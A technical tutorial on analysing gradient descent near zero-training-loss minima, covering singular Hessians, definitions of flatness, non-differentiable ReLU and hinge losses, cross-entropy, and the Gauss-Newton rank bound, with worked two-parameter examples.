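# Singular Hessians and non-differentiable losses at zero training loss: how to analyse gradient descent there

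## What standard local analysis assumes about a minimum

Fitting a model to data means searching for values of its adjustable numbers, the *parameters*, that make a measure of error, the *loss*, small. Gradient descent, the simplest such search and the basis of most methods for training neural networks, repeatedly moves the parameters a short way in the direction in which the loss falls fastest. Local analysis is the study of what happens once the parameters are near a minimum. The textbook version assumes that the loss is smooth and that it curves upwards in every direction from the minimum. Large neural networks commonly violate the second assumption and sometimes the first. They can have so many parameters that a continuum of settings fits the training data exactly, and the loss cannot curve upwards along that continuum because it stays at zero there.

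### Loss, gradient and curvature

Let a model have p parameters, which form a vector θ, and let the training data supply n target numbers, one for each output on each training example. The residual rᵢ(θ) is the model's i-th prediction minus its target. The loss is half the sum of the squared residuals:

L(θ) = ½ (r₁(θ)² + … + rₙ(θ)²)

The factor of one half cancels the 2 that comes from differentiating the square. The loss is never negative, and it equals zero exactly when the model fits every training example. The parameter settings where that happens make up the *zero-loss set*.

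The *Jacobian* J is the n-by-p matrix of first derivatives of the model's outputs: row i, column j holds the rate at which prediction i changes with parameter j. The targets are constants, so the residuals have the same derivatives. By the chain rule the gradient of the loss is ∇L = Jᵀr, where r is the vector of residuals. Gradient descent with step size η is the rule

θₖ₊₁ = θₖ − η ∇L(θₖ)

The *Hessian* H is the p-by-p matrix of second derivatives of the loss. When these are continuous, H is symmetric, so it has p real eigenvalues with perpendicular eigenvectors. Each eigenvalue is a curvature, the second derivative of the loss along the straight line through the point in the direction of the eigenvector. A Hessian is *positive definite* if all its eigenvalues are positive and *singular* if at least one is zero. The directions v with Hv = 0 form its *kernel*. The largest eigenvalue is the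 *sharpness*. *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?* (2026) uses the same definition but warns that other works define the term differently.

### The textbook theorem

Suppose the loss is twice continuously differentiable near a point θ*, the gradient is zero there, and every eigenvalue of H(θ*) lies between a number μ > 0 and a number λ. Then θ* is an isolated minimum. Gradient descent with step size 1/λ converges to it from any close enough start, and each step multiplies the distance to θ* by at most about 1 − μ/λ.

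The proof takes a few lines. Write eₖ = θₖ − θ* for the error after k steps. Since the gradient vanishes at θ*, integrating the second derivatives along the segment from θ* to θₖ recovers the gradient at θₖ:

∇L(θₖ) = Gₖeₖ, where Gₖ = ∫₀¹ H(θ* + t eₖ) dt

The matrix Gₖ is the average Hessian along the segment. Putting this into the update rule gives

eₖ₊₁ = (I − ηGₖ) eₖ

The Hessian is continuous, so for any small δ > 0 there is a ball around θ* inside which the eigenvalues of Gₖ lie between μ − δ and λ + δ. With η = 1/λ, the eigenvalues of I − ηGₖ then lie between −δ/λ and 1 − (μ − δ)/λ. Because μ ≤ λ, the upper bound is the larger in absolute value, and it is below 1 when δ < μ. The error therefore shrinks at every step and the iterates stay in the ball. As they approach θ*, we can take δ toward 0, so the contraction factor approaches 1 − μ/λ.

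*Opt notes*, a set of lecture notes on optimisation, specifies how close to the minimum is close enough. If the Hessian changes by at most M per unit of distance, any start within 2μ/M of the minimum is close enough, and the step size 2/(λ + μ) gives a convergence factor of 1 − 2μ/(λ + 3μ) per step. The only eigenvalues in these bounds are those at the minimum, so the loss can be non-convex further away.

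The theorem holds for any positive μ, however small, though its guarantee may be useless in practice. If μ is a hundredth of λ, gradient descent needs about 460 steps to cut the error a hundredfold; if μ is a millionth of λ, it needs about 4.6 million. The region where the guarantee holds also shrinks in proportion to μ. At μ = 0, the contraction factor is exactly 1 and the region has radius zero, so the theorem no longer guarantees convergence.

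Other standard results depend on the same assumption. One is that there is a single limit point, which can be specified in advance and used to measure errors. Another is the speed of Newton's method, which replaces the step size with the inverse of the Hessian. Under the assumptions of *Opt notes*, if the method starts within 2μ/(3M) of the minimum, each new error is at most 3M/(2μ) times the square of the previous one. This bound grows without limit as μ goes to zero, and at μ = 0 the Hessian at the minimum has no inverse. *Fast convergence to non-isolated minima* (Rebjock and Boumal, 2024) gives the one-variable loss x⁴ as an example where both Newton's method and gradient descent slow down. Newton's method only multiplies the error by 2/3 at each step, and the error of gradient descent eventually falls roughly like one over the square root of the number of steps.

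Stability analysis also relies on the Hessian having no zero eigenvalues. Chemnitz, Engel and colleagues (2025), in *A Dynamical Systems Perspective on the Analysis of Neural Networks*, treat one step of gradient descent as a map, with each minimum a fixed point. The derivative of the map at a minimum is I − ηH, where η is the step size and H is the Hessian. If all eigenvalues of I − ηH are smaller than 1 in size, gradient descent stays near the minimum and converges to it from a set of nearby starting points with positive volume. For a positive definite Hessian with largest eigenvalue λ, this condition is η < 2/λ. If any eigenvalue of I − ηH exceeds 1 in size, gradient descent does not converge in this way. A zero eigenvalue of H becomes an eigenvalue of exactly 1 in I − ηH, whatever the step size, so the test is inconclusive unless another eigenvalue exceeds 1 in size.

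### Why exact fits come in continua

The literature uses "overparameterised" in two senses, and they do not always coincide.

In the more common sense, a model is overparameterised when it has more parameters than residuals (p > n). An exact fit solves n equations, rᵢ(θ) = 0, in p unknowns. Each equation typically removes one dimension, leaving a set of exact fits with p − n dimensions. A model with 1,000 parameters and 100 single-output training examples would typically have a 900-dimensional set of exact fits, if it has any. Cooper (2018), in *The Loss Landscape of Overparameterized Neural Networks*, proved this count for networks with smooth activation functions, allowing for an arbitrarily small change to the training targets. When p < n, there is generically no exact fit, as Chemnitz and colleagues point out.

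Model size does not determine which case applies. Liu, Zhu and Belkin (2020), in *Loss landscapes and optimization in over-parameterized non-linear systems and neural networks*, note that models with billions of parameters often train on datasets that impose a comparable number of constraints. Such a model may look overparameterised for most of training and still be unable to fit the data exactly.

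The other sense of overparameterisation compares the model with the function it is learning. Zhou, Ge and Jin (2021), in *A Local Convergence Theory for Mildly Over-Parameterized Two-Layer Neural Network*, train a "student" network on the outputs of a fixed "teacher" network and call the student overparameterised when it has more neurons than the teacher. Their loss averages over all possible inputs, so in effect n is infinite and no student has p > n, but an overparameterised student can still have a continuum of exact fits. In their set-up, a student neuron with weight vector w contributes ‖w‖·|w·x| to the output on input x. If the teacher has one neuron, with unit weight vector w*, then two student neurons with weight vectors √s·w* and √(1 − s)·w* contribute s|w*·x| and (1 − s)|w*·x|. These add up to the teacher's output for every s between 0 and 1, which gives a curve of exact fits.

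Adding a second student neuron can also make the loss grow more slowly than a quadratic in a direction that leads away from the zero-loss set, which counting parameters would not have predicted. With a single student neuron at a small angle δ to the teacher's, the loss is of order δ², as one expects from a positive definite Hessian. Zhou and colleagues show that two student neurons tilted by δ on opposite sides of the teacher can reduce the loss to order δ³. This pair does not lie on the curve of exact fits, because in their model every exact fit has each student neuron pointing along a teacher neuron.

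A continuum of minima rules out a positive definite Hessian. The Hessian measures how the gradient changes, and the gradient is zero everywhere on the set, so the Hessian maps any direction tangent to the set to zero.

### Three test losses

A model with two parameters, a and b, is enough to show most of the difficulties. The model is a two-layer network with no activation function, which multiplies its input by a and then by b. It has one training example, with input 1, so its prediction is ab.

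With target 1 and the half-squared loss, this gives **test loss A = ½(ab − 1)²**. Its zero-loss set is the hyperbola ab = 1, a smooth curve with two branches. With target 0 it gives **test loss B = ½(ab)²**, whose zero-loss set is the two coordinate axes. This set is not a smooth curve at the origin, where the axes cross. **Test loss C = |ab − 1|** uses target 1 again but replaces half the squared residual with its absolute value. Cooper remarks that this substitution leaves the zero-loss set unchanged, so C vanishes on the same hyperbola as A. But C has a kink there, so its slope jumps across the curve and it has no gradient on the curve itself.

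Loss A is the mildest of the three, but the theorem already does not apply to it. Its Jacobian is the row (b, a), and its gradient is (ab − 1)·(b, a). Its second derivatives are b² with respect to a twice, a² with respect to b twice, and 2ab − 1 for the mixed term. At (1, 1) every entry of the Hessian is 1, so the eigenvalues are 2, in the direction (1, 1), and 0, in the direction (1, −1), which is tangent to the hyperbola.

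The proof fails at (1, 1), where λ = 2 and μ = 0. The identity eₖ₊₁ = (I − ηGₖ)eₖ still holds, because it needs only continuous second derivatives. But the eigenvalues of Gₖ now lie between −δ and 2 + δ, so the bound on the contraction factor becomes 1 + δ/2, which is above 1 for every δ > 0. The conclusion is also false at this minimum. If gradient descent starts at (1.1, 1/1.1), another point on the hyperbola, it never moves, so its distance to (1, 1) stays at about 0.135.

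Yet gradient descent converges quickly on A, though to a different exact fit. From (1.2, 1), with the theorem's step size of ½, the loss falls from 0.02 to about 0.0005 after one step and about 2 × 10⁻¹² after two, with the parameters near (1.114, 0.898). The textbook argument fails here because it measures the distance to one chosen minimum, while only the distance to the whole set of minima shrinks to zero. For losses of the form ½(f(θ) − y)², such as A, *Convergence Rates for Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (2025) accordingly splits the motion into one coordinate along the zero-loss set and another perpendicular to it.

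Convex analysis can handle singular Hessians, but it also fails here because A is not convex near its minima. At (1.1, 1.1) the Hessian of A has eigenvalues 2.63 and −0.21, and the smaller eigenvalue is negative at every point with ab > 1, however close to the hyperbola. Liu and colleagues argue that this is normal, and that unless the set of exact fits is straight, the loss is not convex in any neighbourhood of any of them.

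### What "flat" can mean

Josz (2025), in *On the geometry of flat minima*, finds no commonly agreed definition of flatness. At least three usages of the term matter for local analysis.

A minimum has *zero curvature in some direction* when its Hessian has a nontrivial kernel, and a *flat direction* is a direction in that kernel. The loss need not be constant along a straight line in a flat direction. For example, moving from (1, 1) by t in a and −t in b changes loss A from 0 to ½t⁴. The loss stays at zero along the hyperbola, which curves away from that line.

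*Low sharpness* means that the Hessian's largest eigenvalue is small. On the hyperbola the Hessian of A has eigenvalues a² + b² and 0, so the sharpness is 2 at (1, 1) and 4.25 at (2, ½). Both points have exactly one flat direction, but in this literature (1, 1) is a "flat minimum" and (2, ½) is less flat. Other authors use the trace of the Hessian, the sum of its eigenvalues. For A the two measures are equal because only one eigenvalue is non-zero. *Sharpness of Minima in Deep Matrix Factorization* (2025) describes how, for products of matrices, a scaled trace and the largest eigenvalue can be smallest at different minima. Both measures depend only on second derivatives. Josz's example, the loss y² + x²y⁴, has sharpness 2 at every point of its zero-loss set, the line y = 0, although its fourth-order growth makes the origin flatter than the other points.

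*Constant loss in a whole neighbourhood* is by far the strongest property. The loss ½·max(0, w)² has it at every w < 0, where gradient descent does not move. None of the three test losses has it at any zero-loss point. Loss B comes closest. At the origin all its second derivatives are zero, so the sharpness is zero and every direction is flat, but B equals ½t⁴ at (t, t). A singular Hessian, even one that is entirely zero, is therefore no evidence that the loss is constant nearby. An older and looser notion, which Josz traces to Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, requires only a connected region of minima where the loss is nearly constant. Defining it precisely by the volume of the region below a given loss level is problematic, because that volume is infinite even for (ab − 1)², which is twice loss A.

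### The order of checks

Faced with a zero-loss point, an analyst cannot start from the convergence rate. Several things have to come first, roughly in this order:

1. Establish which derivatives of the loss exist at the point. An absolute-value loss can remove the gradient, and an activation function with a kink can remove the Hessian while leaving the gradient in place.
2. If the Hessian exists, find its kernel and count the dimensions.
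3. Determine whether the zero-loss set is a smooth surface near the point, and compare its dimension with that of the kernel.
4. If the set is smooth and the dimensions match, look for a linear rate towards the set. The Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition, a lower bound on the squared gradient in terms of the loss, takes over the job of the positive definite Hessian.
5. If the kernel is larger than the set accounts for, work out how fast the loss grows in the surplus directions. Growth slower than quadratic usually costs gradient descent its linear rate, and measuring it takes more than second derivatives.
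6. Compare the step size with the sharpness along the set, since this limits which exact fits gradient descent can settle on.
7. If the loss has a kink along the set, as C does, replace curvature by slope. Off the hyperbola the gradient of C has length √(a² + b²), which does not shrink to zero as the parameters approach the curve, so a constant step size will generally carry them back and forth across it.

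## Which derivatives of the loss exist at a zero-loss point

Everything after the first item on that checklist presupposes derivatives, so the analysis begins with three questions:

1. Is the *per-example loss*, the function that turns one prediction and its target into an error, smooth where it reaches zero? Half the squared residual is. The absolute value of the residual has a kink there.
2. Is the model smooth in its parameters at every training input? A network whose units apply a smooth function such as tanh is. A network of *rectified linear units*, or ReLUs, may not be. Each ReLU forms a weighted sum z of its inputs and outputs ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which has a kink at z = 0.
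3. Does the loss reach zero at finite parameter values? With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, it does not.

Three yeses guarantee a Hessian. After a no, what survives depends on the combination of loss and model.

| Loss and model | Gradient at a zero-loss point | Hessian at a zero-loss point |
|---|---|---|
| Squared loss, smooth units | Zero | Exists |
| Squared loss, ReLU units | Zero | Exists if no unit is on its kink; otherwise usually missing |
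| Hinge loss, ReLU units | Zero inside the zero-loss region, usually missing on its edge | Zero inside the region, usually missing on its edge |
| Absolute error, or the square root of the squared loss | Usually missing | Usually missing |
| Cross-entropy | No such point | No such point |

### Squared loss with ReLU units: the gradient survives

A network with one hidden unit and output a·ReLU(w) on the input 1 is not differentiable at (a, w) = (1, 0), because its slope in w jumps from 0 to 1 there. If the target is 0, this is a zero-loss point, and the squared loss still has a gradient there, equal to zero.

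*Landscape analysis for shallow neural networks* (Cheridito, Jentzen and Rossmannek, 2021) proves this for networks with one input and one hidden layer, with a loss that integrates the squared error over an interval of inputs. The proof carries over to a finite training set and to any depth because it only requires the network's outputs to be *locally Lipschitz*. This means that near a given point θ* there is a constant K such that moving the parameters by δ changes the vector of n outputs by at most K‖δ‖. ReLU networks have this property because they only chain weighted sums with functions whose slope never exceeds 1.

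At a zero-loss point all residuals are zero, so after a move δ the residual vector has length at most K‖δ‖. Hence

0 ≤ L(θ* + δ) ≤ ½K²‖δ‖²

The loss L has gradient g at θ* if the error of the linear approximation L(θ*) + g·δ shrinks faster than ‖δ‖. With g = 0 and L(θ*) = 0, that error is L(θ* + δ), which shrinks at least as fast as ‖δ‖², so the gradient exists and equals zero.

The lemma applies only at the zero-loss point itself, and the loss can still have kinks arbitrarily close to it. With a bias b added to the example, the output is b + a·ReLU(w), and the target is still 0. The loss and its gradient are both zero at (a, w, b) = (1, 0, 0), but at (1, 0, 0.01) the slope of the loss in w jumps from 0 to 0.01. Such jumps shrink to zero near the zero-loss point because the gradient does. Wherever the outputs are differentiable, the gradient is Jᵀr. The Jacobian J has norm at most K and the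 residual vector r has norm at most K‖δ‖, so the gradient has norm at most K²‖δ‖.

The lemma also implies that the slope training software assigns to ReLU at zero does not affect the gradient at an exact fit, because the residuals that multiply that slope are zero. The slope is commonly set to 0, though any value between 0 and 1 is defensible.

The simplest example is the loss ½(ReLU(w) − y)², which is differentiable at w = 0 only when the residual there is zero. For w < 0 the loss is constant at ½y², so its slope is 0. For w > 0 the loss is ½(w − y)², whose slope tends to −y as w falls to 0. The slope therefore jumps by |y|, the size of the residual at w = 0. If y = 1, the slope jumps from 0 to −1, and the exact fit is at w = 1. If y = −1, no exact fit exists, and w = 0 is the edge of a region where the loss is constant at ½. If y = 0, the point w = 0 is an exact fit, and the slope is max(0,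 w), which is continuous.

For y = 0, the second derivative does not exist at w = 0, because it is 0 on the left and 1 on the right. Software that differentiates the formula twice still returns 0 or 1 there, depending on whether it takes ReLU's slope at zero to be 0 or 1, so a computed Hessian does not prove that the Hessian exists.

One can still expand the loss to second order, provided that the coefficients may depend on the direction of the move. Yun, Sra and Jadbabaie (2018), in *Efficiently Testing Local Optimality and Escaping Saddles for ReLU Networks*, derive such an expansion for networks with one hidden layer. If M pairs of a hidden unit and a training example sit exactly on a kink, the possible directions fall into at most 2^M regions, each with its own "gradient" and its own "Hessian". At an exact fit under squared loss the gradients all vanish, since each carries the residuals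 as a factor. What remains, for a small step t in direction v, is

L(θ* + tv) ≈ ½t² (d₁(v)² + … + dₙ(v)²)

where dᵢ(v) is the rate at which prediction i starts to change as the parameters set off in direction v. With a true Hessian, the directions without quadratic growth form a linear subspace, so that if v is one of them then −v is too. Here that can fail. In ½ReLU(w)² the loss is constant to the left of w = 0 and grows quadratically to the right.

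### The activation margin restores the Hessian

If no unit is at its kink on any training example, the kinks don't affect the derivatives of the loss. Kharel, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization in Nonlinear Least Squares via Learned Feature Geometry*, state this condition for a network with one hidden layer and no biases. The weight vector wⱼ of every hidden unit j must satisfy wⱼ·xᵢ ≠ 0 for every nonzero training input xᵢ. They call this a positive activation margin and show that it is equivalent to the network being twice differentiable in its parameters at those inputs.

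If no weighted sum is zero at the point, the loss has derivatives of every order there. Each weighted sum keeps its sign under small changes of the weights, so near the point, on each training input, each ReLU either outputs zero or passes its input through unchanged. The outputs are therefore polynomials in the parameters, and so is the squared loss. Unit j can change state on input xᵢ only if its weights move by at least |wⱼ·xᵢ|/‖xᵢ‖, so no unit changes state within a radius equal to the smallest of these ratios. For example, a unit with weights (0.3, −0.2) has a weighted sum of 0.1 on the input (1, 1), and a move of about 0.07 can turn it off.

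For the other direction, suppose wⱼ·xᵢ = 0 for some nonzero xᵢ. The derivative of the network's output on xᵢ with respect to the unit's output weight is ReLU(wⱼ·xᵢ), whose slope in wⱼ jumps at this point. The network's output therefore has no mixed second derivative in wⱼ and the output weight, even if the output weight is zero. An input of zero doesn't cause this problem, because a network without biases outputs 0 on it whatever the parameters.

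A positive margin is a condition on the network, and it is sufficient but not necessary for the loss to have a Hessian. Kharel and colleagues give an example with a penalty on the weights, which also works without the penalty. The loss ½(a·ReLU(w))² is test loss B with a ReLU on one factor. Near the origin, its gradient is third order in the distance from the origin, so the Hessian there exists and is zero, although the network a·ReLU(w) is not twice differentiable at that point. At (a, w) = (1, 0) there is no Hessian, because the loss as a function of w is ½ReLU(w)², which has no second derivative at zero. A minimum need not have a positive margin, so an analyst has to check the margin at the trained point, which takes one weighted sum per unit and training example.

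Theory papers often avoid this problem by averaging the loss over a continuum of inputs, so that shifting a unit's kink slightly affects few inputs, and each of them only slightly. In the setting of Cheridito and colleagues, the averaged loss is continuously differentiable except where some unit has zero weight and zero bias, because every input then lies on that unit's kink. The averaged loss is twice continuously differentiable in the weights and biases of units whose kinks fall strictly inside the interval of inputs.

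Reparameterising the network can remove that exception. In *On the Global Convergence of Gradient Descent for Over-parameterized Models*, Chizat and Bach (2018) replace each weight θ with its signed square θ|θ| and fix the sign of each unit's output. This makes a unit differentiable where all its weights are zero. Other kinks remain on a finite training set. For example, ReLU(u|u| + v|v|) has one at u = 1, v = −1. Results for averaged losses therefore do not automatically apply to the loss that a training run minimises.

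### Hinge loss: a Hessian that is zero or missing

The two-class hinge loss is max(0, 1 − ys), where y is the label, 1 or −1, and s is the score. It is zero whenever the score is on the correct side of zero by at least 1, so the score doesn't have to equal a target value. For the model ab with label 1, the loss is max(0, 1 − ab). It is zero on the region ab ≥ 1, which has positive area, whereas test losses A and C are zero only on the curve ab = 1.

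For the loss max(0, 1 − ab), every derivative is zero where ab > 1. Where ab < 1, the loss is 1 − ab, and its Hessian has zeros on the diagonal and −1 elsewhere, so its eigenvalues are 1 and −1. The gradient does not exist where ab = 1. For example, moving through (1, 1) in the direction (1, 1)/√2, the slope of the loss jumps from −√2 to 0.

This example is typical. Laurent and von Brecht (2018), in *The Multilinear Structure of ReLU Networks*, prove that for ReLU networks trained on the hinge loss, the Hessian at any local minimum is either zero or undefined. The result holds at any depth, for fully connected and convolutional layers, and for *leaky* ReLUs, which have a small positive slope α for negative inputs.

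Their argument starts by fixing which units are on and which hinge terms are positive for every training example. This divides parameter space into finitely many open cells, with the kinks on the boundaries between them. Within a cell, each ReLU multiplies its input by a fixed number, 0 or 1 (or α for a leaky one), and each hinge term behaves the same way. Multiplying everything out turns the loss into a sum of products, each containing at most one parameter from each layer. These products are *multilinear*, meaning linear in each layer when the other layers stay fixed.

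No product contains the same parameter twice, so the second derivative with respect to any single parameter is zero. These second derivatives are the diagonal entries of the Hessian, so its trace is zero. A nonzero Hessian must then have both a positive and a negative eigenvalue, which cannot happen at a minimum inside a cell. The Hessian at any such minimum is therefore zero.

A zero Hessian at a point does not prove that the loss is constant nearby. The product abc, for example, has a zero Hessian at the origin but is not constant around it. To prove constancy, Laurent and von Brecht use the fact that the loss is *harmonic* within each cell, meaning that its second derivatives sum to zero everywhere in the cell. The loss at a point then equals its average over any ball around that point within the cell. At a local minimum inside a cell, no nearby value is lower, so none can be higher, and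 the loss is constant around the minimum. Since the loss is a polynomial within the cell, it is constant on the whole cell. Every local minimum therefore lies in a cell of constant loss or on a boundary between cells.

For zero-loss minima they prove the stronger result that each lies in a cell of constant zero loss or on the edge of one. The proof moves the point slightly, in two steps. Multiplying the output weights and output biases by a number just above 1 pushes every score that had reached the required margin strictly beyond it. Then raising the hidden biases a little, by larger amounts in later layers, switches on every unit that was exactly on its kink. The new point has zero loss and lies strictly inside a cell, and it approaches the original point as the changes shrink to zero. In the example above, this moves (1, 1) to a point with ab slightly greater than 1.

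The loss can also be constant on a region where it is positive. With plain ReLUs, this can happen when a training example activates no hidden unit, because small changes to those units' weights then leave its score unchanged. For one hidden layer and two linearly separable classes, Laurent and von Brecht show that every bad local minimum arises this way. For fully connected leaky ReLU networks and typical data, the loss is zero on every region where it is constant.

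The theorem does not apply to the squared loss, because that loss squares the multilinear outputs. Within a cell, its second derivative in a parameter θⱼ is the sum over the residuals of (∂rᵢ/∂θⱼ)², and this sum is usually positive. A minimum can therefore lie inside a cell and have a nonzero Hessian, as the minimum of test loss A at (1, 1) does.

### Absolute error and the square root of the loss

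The absolute error |r₁| + … + |rₙ| can have kinks even when the model is smooth, because the per-example loss has a kink at zero. Where rᵢ = 0 and the gradient of rᵢ is not zero, |rᵢ| rises at the same positive rate on both sides of the surface rᵢ = 0, so it has no derivative there. Where both rᵢ and its gradient are zero, |rᵢ| is at most of second order in the distance from the point, so its gradient is also zero. For example, |ab| has a kink at (1, 0), but at the origin its gradient is zero and its Hessian does not exist.

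Taking the square root of the squared loss creates the same kind of kink, because √L is the length of the residual vector divided by √2. For test loss A this gives |ab − 1|/√2, which is C up to a constant factor. With several residuals, the absolute error has a kink wherever any one residual crosses zero, even if the others are large, while √L has a kink at positive loss only if the model has one.

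Where the gradient does not exist, the *Clarke subdifferential* can take its place. Laurent and von Brecht use this set, as do Yun and colleagues. It contains every limit of gradients at nearby differentiable points and all weighted averages of those limits. At every local minimum it contains the zero vector. At (1, 1), it contains only the zero vector for loss A. For the hinge loss max(0, 1 − ab) it is the segment from (−1, −1) to (0, 0), and for C it is the segment from (−1, −1) to (1, 1). Zero is in the middle of the segment for C because C rises on both sides of the hyperbola, whereas the hinge loss rises on only one. This difference matters for gradient descent with a constant step size.

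### Cross-entropy has no zero-loss point

Cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the probability that a classifier gives to the correct class. For two classes, with label y = ±1 and score s, it equals log(1 + e^(−ys)). This function is smooth and convex in s, so all its derivatives with respect to s exist, but it is positive at every finite score. With more classes, the loss is still smooth and convex in the scores, and it stays positive at finite scores because softmax never gives a probability of exactly 1.

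For the model ab with label 1, the logistic loss is about 0.0067 at ab = 5, 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ at ab = 10 and 2 × 10⁻⁹ at ab = 20. It has no minimum, and its only critical point is the origin, a saddle where the loss is log 2 ≈ 0.69. Along a = b, both Hessian eigenvalues are positive once ab is large enough. At ab = 10 they are about 8.6 × 10⁻⁴ and 4.5 × 10⁻⁵. These positive eigenvalues do not mean that a strict minimum is nearby, and both tend to zero as the parameters grow. Because the parameters have no finite limit to expand around, a local analysis at zero loss is impossible, and one has to study how the direction of the parameter vector behaves as its length goes to infinity.

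A training log may still show a loss of exactly zero, because evaluating the formula as written in 32-bit arithmetic rounds 1 + e^(−ab) to 1 once ab exceeds about 17. Perfect classification accuracy does not imply zero loss either, since it only requires each score to have the correct sign.

Two common modifications make the loss reach its minimum at a finite point. If the target is a probability q strictly between 0 and 1, as in *label smoothing*, the loss is smallest at the finite score log(q/(1 − q)). The minimum value is positive, but the excess over it is smooth and reaches zero there, so the other two questions apply to the excess. A penalty on the size of the parameters also puts the minimum at finite parameters, where the loss is positive.

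### Does it matter that kinks have no volume?

Many analyses ignore kinks because they form a set of volume zero, or *measure zero*. The kinks of ReLU networks do have measure zero. Laurent and von Brecht prove this for units with biases by noting that each kink condition fixes one bias as a function of the other parameters, so the kinks lie on finitely many surfaces with no volume. The loss therefore has a gradient, with probability one, at a starting point drawn from a continuous distribution.

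This covers most of parameter space, but minima are not random points. Yun and colleagues object that critical points "are precisely such 'non-generic' points". When p > n, the zero-loss set of a squared loss typically has volume zero, as does the set of kinks, but their volumes don't determine whether they intersect. For C, the kinks are exactly the minima.

Gradient descent can also converge to a kink from ordinary starting points. On ½ReLU(w)² with step size ½, w halves at every step, so every start with w > 0 converges to the kink at w = 0. With step size 1 it lands there in one step. For step sizes below 1 the iterates stay at w > 0, where the curvature is 1, and this curvature gives the correct convergence rate. A textbook analysis at the limit point would still fail because the loss has no Hessian there.

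To look for kinks at the end of training, Yun and colleagues trained ReLU networks with one hidden layer 280 times on random data with squared error. They then counted the pairs of hidden unit and training example whose weighted sum was within 10⁻⁵ of zero. With 10 input dimensions, one hidden unit and 1,000 examples, they found 7.25 such pairs on average. For data in general position, at most 10 examples can sit exactly on that unit's kink. With 1,000 dimensions, 10 units and 10,000 examples, the average was about 1,058. These networks all ended far from zero loss. The experiment excluded wider networks because they came close to zero loss, which made the per-example gradients too small for some of the estimates.

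The evidence shows that minima at positive loss are often on kinks, but there is a reason not to extend this to exact fits. A kink can hold gradient descent in a valley only if the slope jumps there, and under squared loss the jump is proportional to the residual, so it vanishes at zero residual. Requiring a unit to be at its kink also typically lowers the dimension of the set of exact fits by one, so most exact fits should have a positive activation margin.

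A theorem in *Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks Have a Favorable Loss Landscape* (Karhadkar, Murray and colleagues, 2023) supports this for networks with one input and one hidden layer. If the numbers of units with positive and with negative output weights are each at least of order n·log(n/ε), then all but a fraction ε of the non-empty regions between kinks contain exact fits. In each of these regions, the exact fits include an affine set (a shifted linear subspace) with n fewer dimensions than the surrounding space.

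Exact fits away from kinks are plentiful, at least in that setting, but gradient descent does not pick among exact fits at random. On ½ReLU(w)², it always converges to the kink at w = 0 when it starts from w > 0. Some convergence proofs rule this out by showing that the neurons' pre-activations stay away from zero throughout training. Without such a proof, it is safest to compute the activation margin at the trained parameters and trust the Hessian only within that radius.

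## Why the Hessian has zero eigenvalues, and how many

At an exact fit where the second derivatives exist, the Jacobian alone determines how many eigenvalues of the Hessian are zero. This is because the Hessian is the sum of two terms, and one of them is zero when the residuals are zero.

### The decomposition and the rank bound

Differentiating L = ½(r₁² + … + rₙ²) with respect to θⱼ gives Σᵢ rᵢ ∂rᵢ/∂θⱼ. Differentiating again, with respect to θₖ, the product rule gives two sums:

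∂²L/∂θⱼ∂θₖ = Σᵢ (∂rᵢ/∂θⱼ)(∂rᵢ/∂θₖ) + Σᵢ rᵢ ∂²rᵢ/∂θⱼ∂θₖ

In matrix form,

H = JᵀJ + Σᵢ rᵢ ∇²rᵢ

JᵀJ, often called the *Gauss-Newton matrix*, is the Jacobian part, and the sum is the residual part. With another per-example loss, such as cross-entropy, the Jacobian part becomes JᵀDJ, where D holds the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs. In the residual part, the loss's first derivatives replace the residuals.

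At an exact fit every rᵢ is zero, so H = JᵀJ. The curvature along a direction v is vᵀHv = ‖Jv‖². It is never negative, and it is zero exactly when Jv = 0, meaning that moving along v changes no prediction to first order. The Hessian and the Jacobian therefore have the same kernel. Since J has n rows, its rank is at most n, and at least p − n eigenvalues of H are zero. The non-zero eigenvalues of JᵀJ are also those of JJᵀ, which is n by n and easier to handle when n is small.

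Take a network with two inputs, two ReLU units and no biases, whose output is a₁ReLU(w₁·x) + a₂ReLU(w₂·x). It has six parameters. Let w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (0, 1) and a₁ = a₂ = 1, and let the training data be x = (1, 2) with target 3 and x = (2, −1) with target 2. The network fits both examples, and no unit is on its kink. With the parameters in the order w₁, w₂, a₁, a₂, the rows of the Jacobian are

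- (1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 2) for the input (1, 2);
- (2, −1, 0, 0, 2, 0) for the input (2, −1), which leaves the second unit off.

The matrix JJᵀ has 15 and 9 on its diagonal and 2 elsewhere, so its eigenvalues are 12 ± √13, or about 15.6 and 8.4. The 6-by-6 Hessian has these two eigenvalues and four zero eigenvalues, which matches p − n = 4.

### When the count is exactly p − n

The rank bound guarantees at least p − n zero eigenvalues, and there are more when the rows of J are linearly dependent. For example, the Jacobian of test loss B, (b, a), is zero at the origin, so both eigenvalues of the Hessian are zero there even though p − n = 1.

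For the squared loss, Cooper gives conditions under which the Hessian at any exact fit has exactly n positive eigenvalues and p − n zeros. The n residuals must be smooth functions of the p parameters, with p > n, and an exact fit must exist. Each residual must vanish on a smooth surface of dimension p − 1, and these surfaces must cross transversally at every exact fit, meaning that their normal vectors are linearly independent. These conditions should ensure that the Jacobian J has rank n, but smooth surfaces alone do not. For example, the residual θ₁² vanishes on the smooth surface θ₁ = 0, but its gradient is zero there, so it adds nothing to the Hessian.

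J typically has rank n. By Sard's theorem, the predictions a smooth model makes at points where J has rank below n form a set of zero volume in the n-dimensional space of possible targets. So if the targets are drawn from a continuous distribution, J has rank n at every exact fit with probability one. Loss B is an exception because its target is 0, the only value ab takes where its Jacobian vanishes.

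The theorem gives the sign of the n eigenvalues but not their size. For example, if the target in loss B is 10⁻⁶ instead of 0, the Hessian at the exact fit a = b = 0.001 has one positive eigenvalue, as Cooper's count requires, but that eigenvalue is only 2 × 10⁻⁶.

Structured targets can make J lose more rank. In *Depth, Not Data*, Deng, Liao and colleagues (2026) analyse *deep linear networks*, which multiply the input by L weight matrices in turn with no activation function. The inputs are whitened, the target is a matrix of rank r whose non-zero singular values are all equal, and the weights start out aligned with the target. If the weight matrices also start with rank r and equal singular values, the Hessian in the limit has r² large eigenvalues and a second group smaller by a factor of exactly L. With 10 inputs, 10 outputs and r = 2, the network has to match 100 matrix entries, but the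 formulas give only 4 large and 32 smaller eigenvalues, so the other 64 constraints contribute no curvature.

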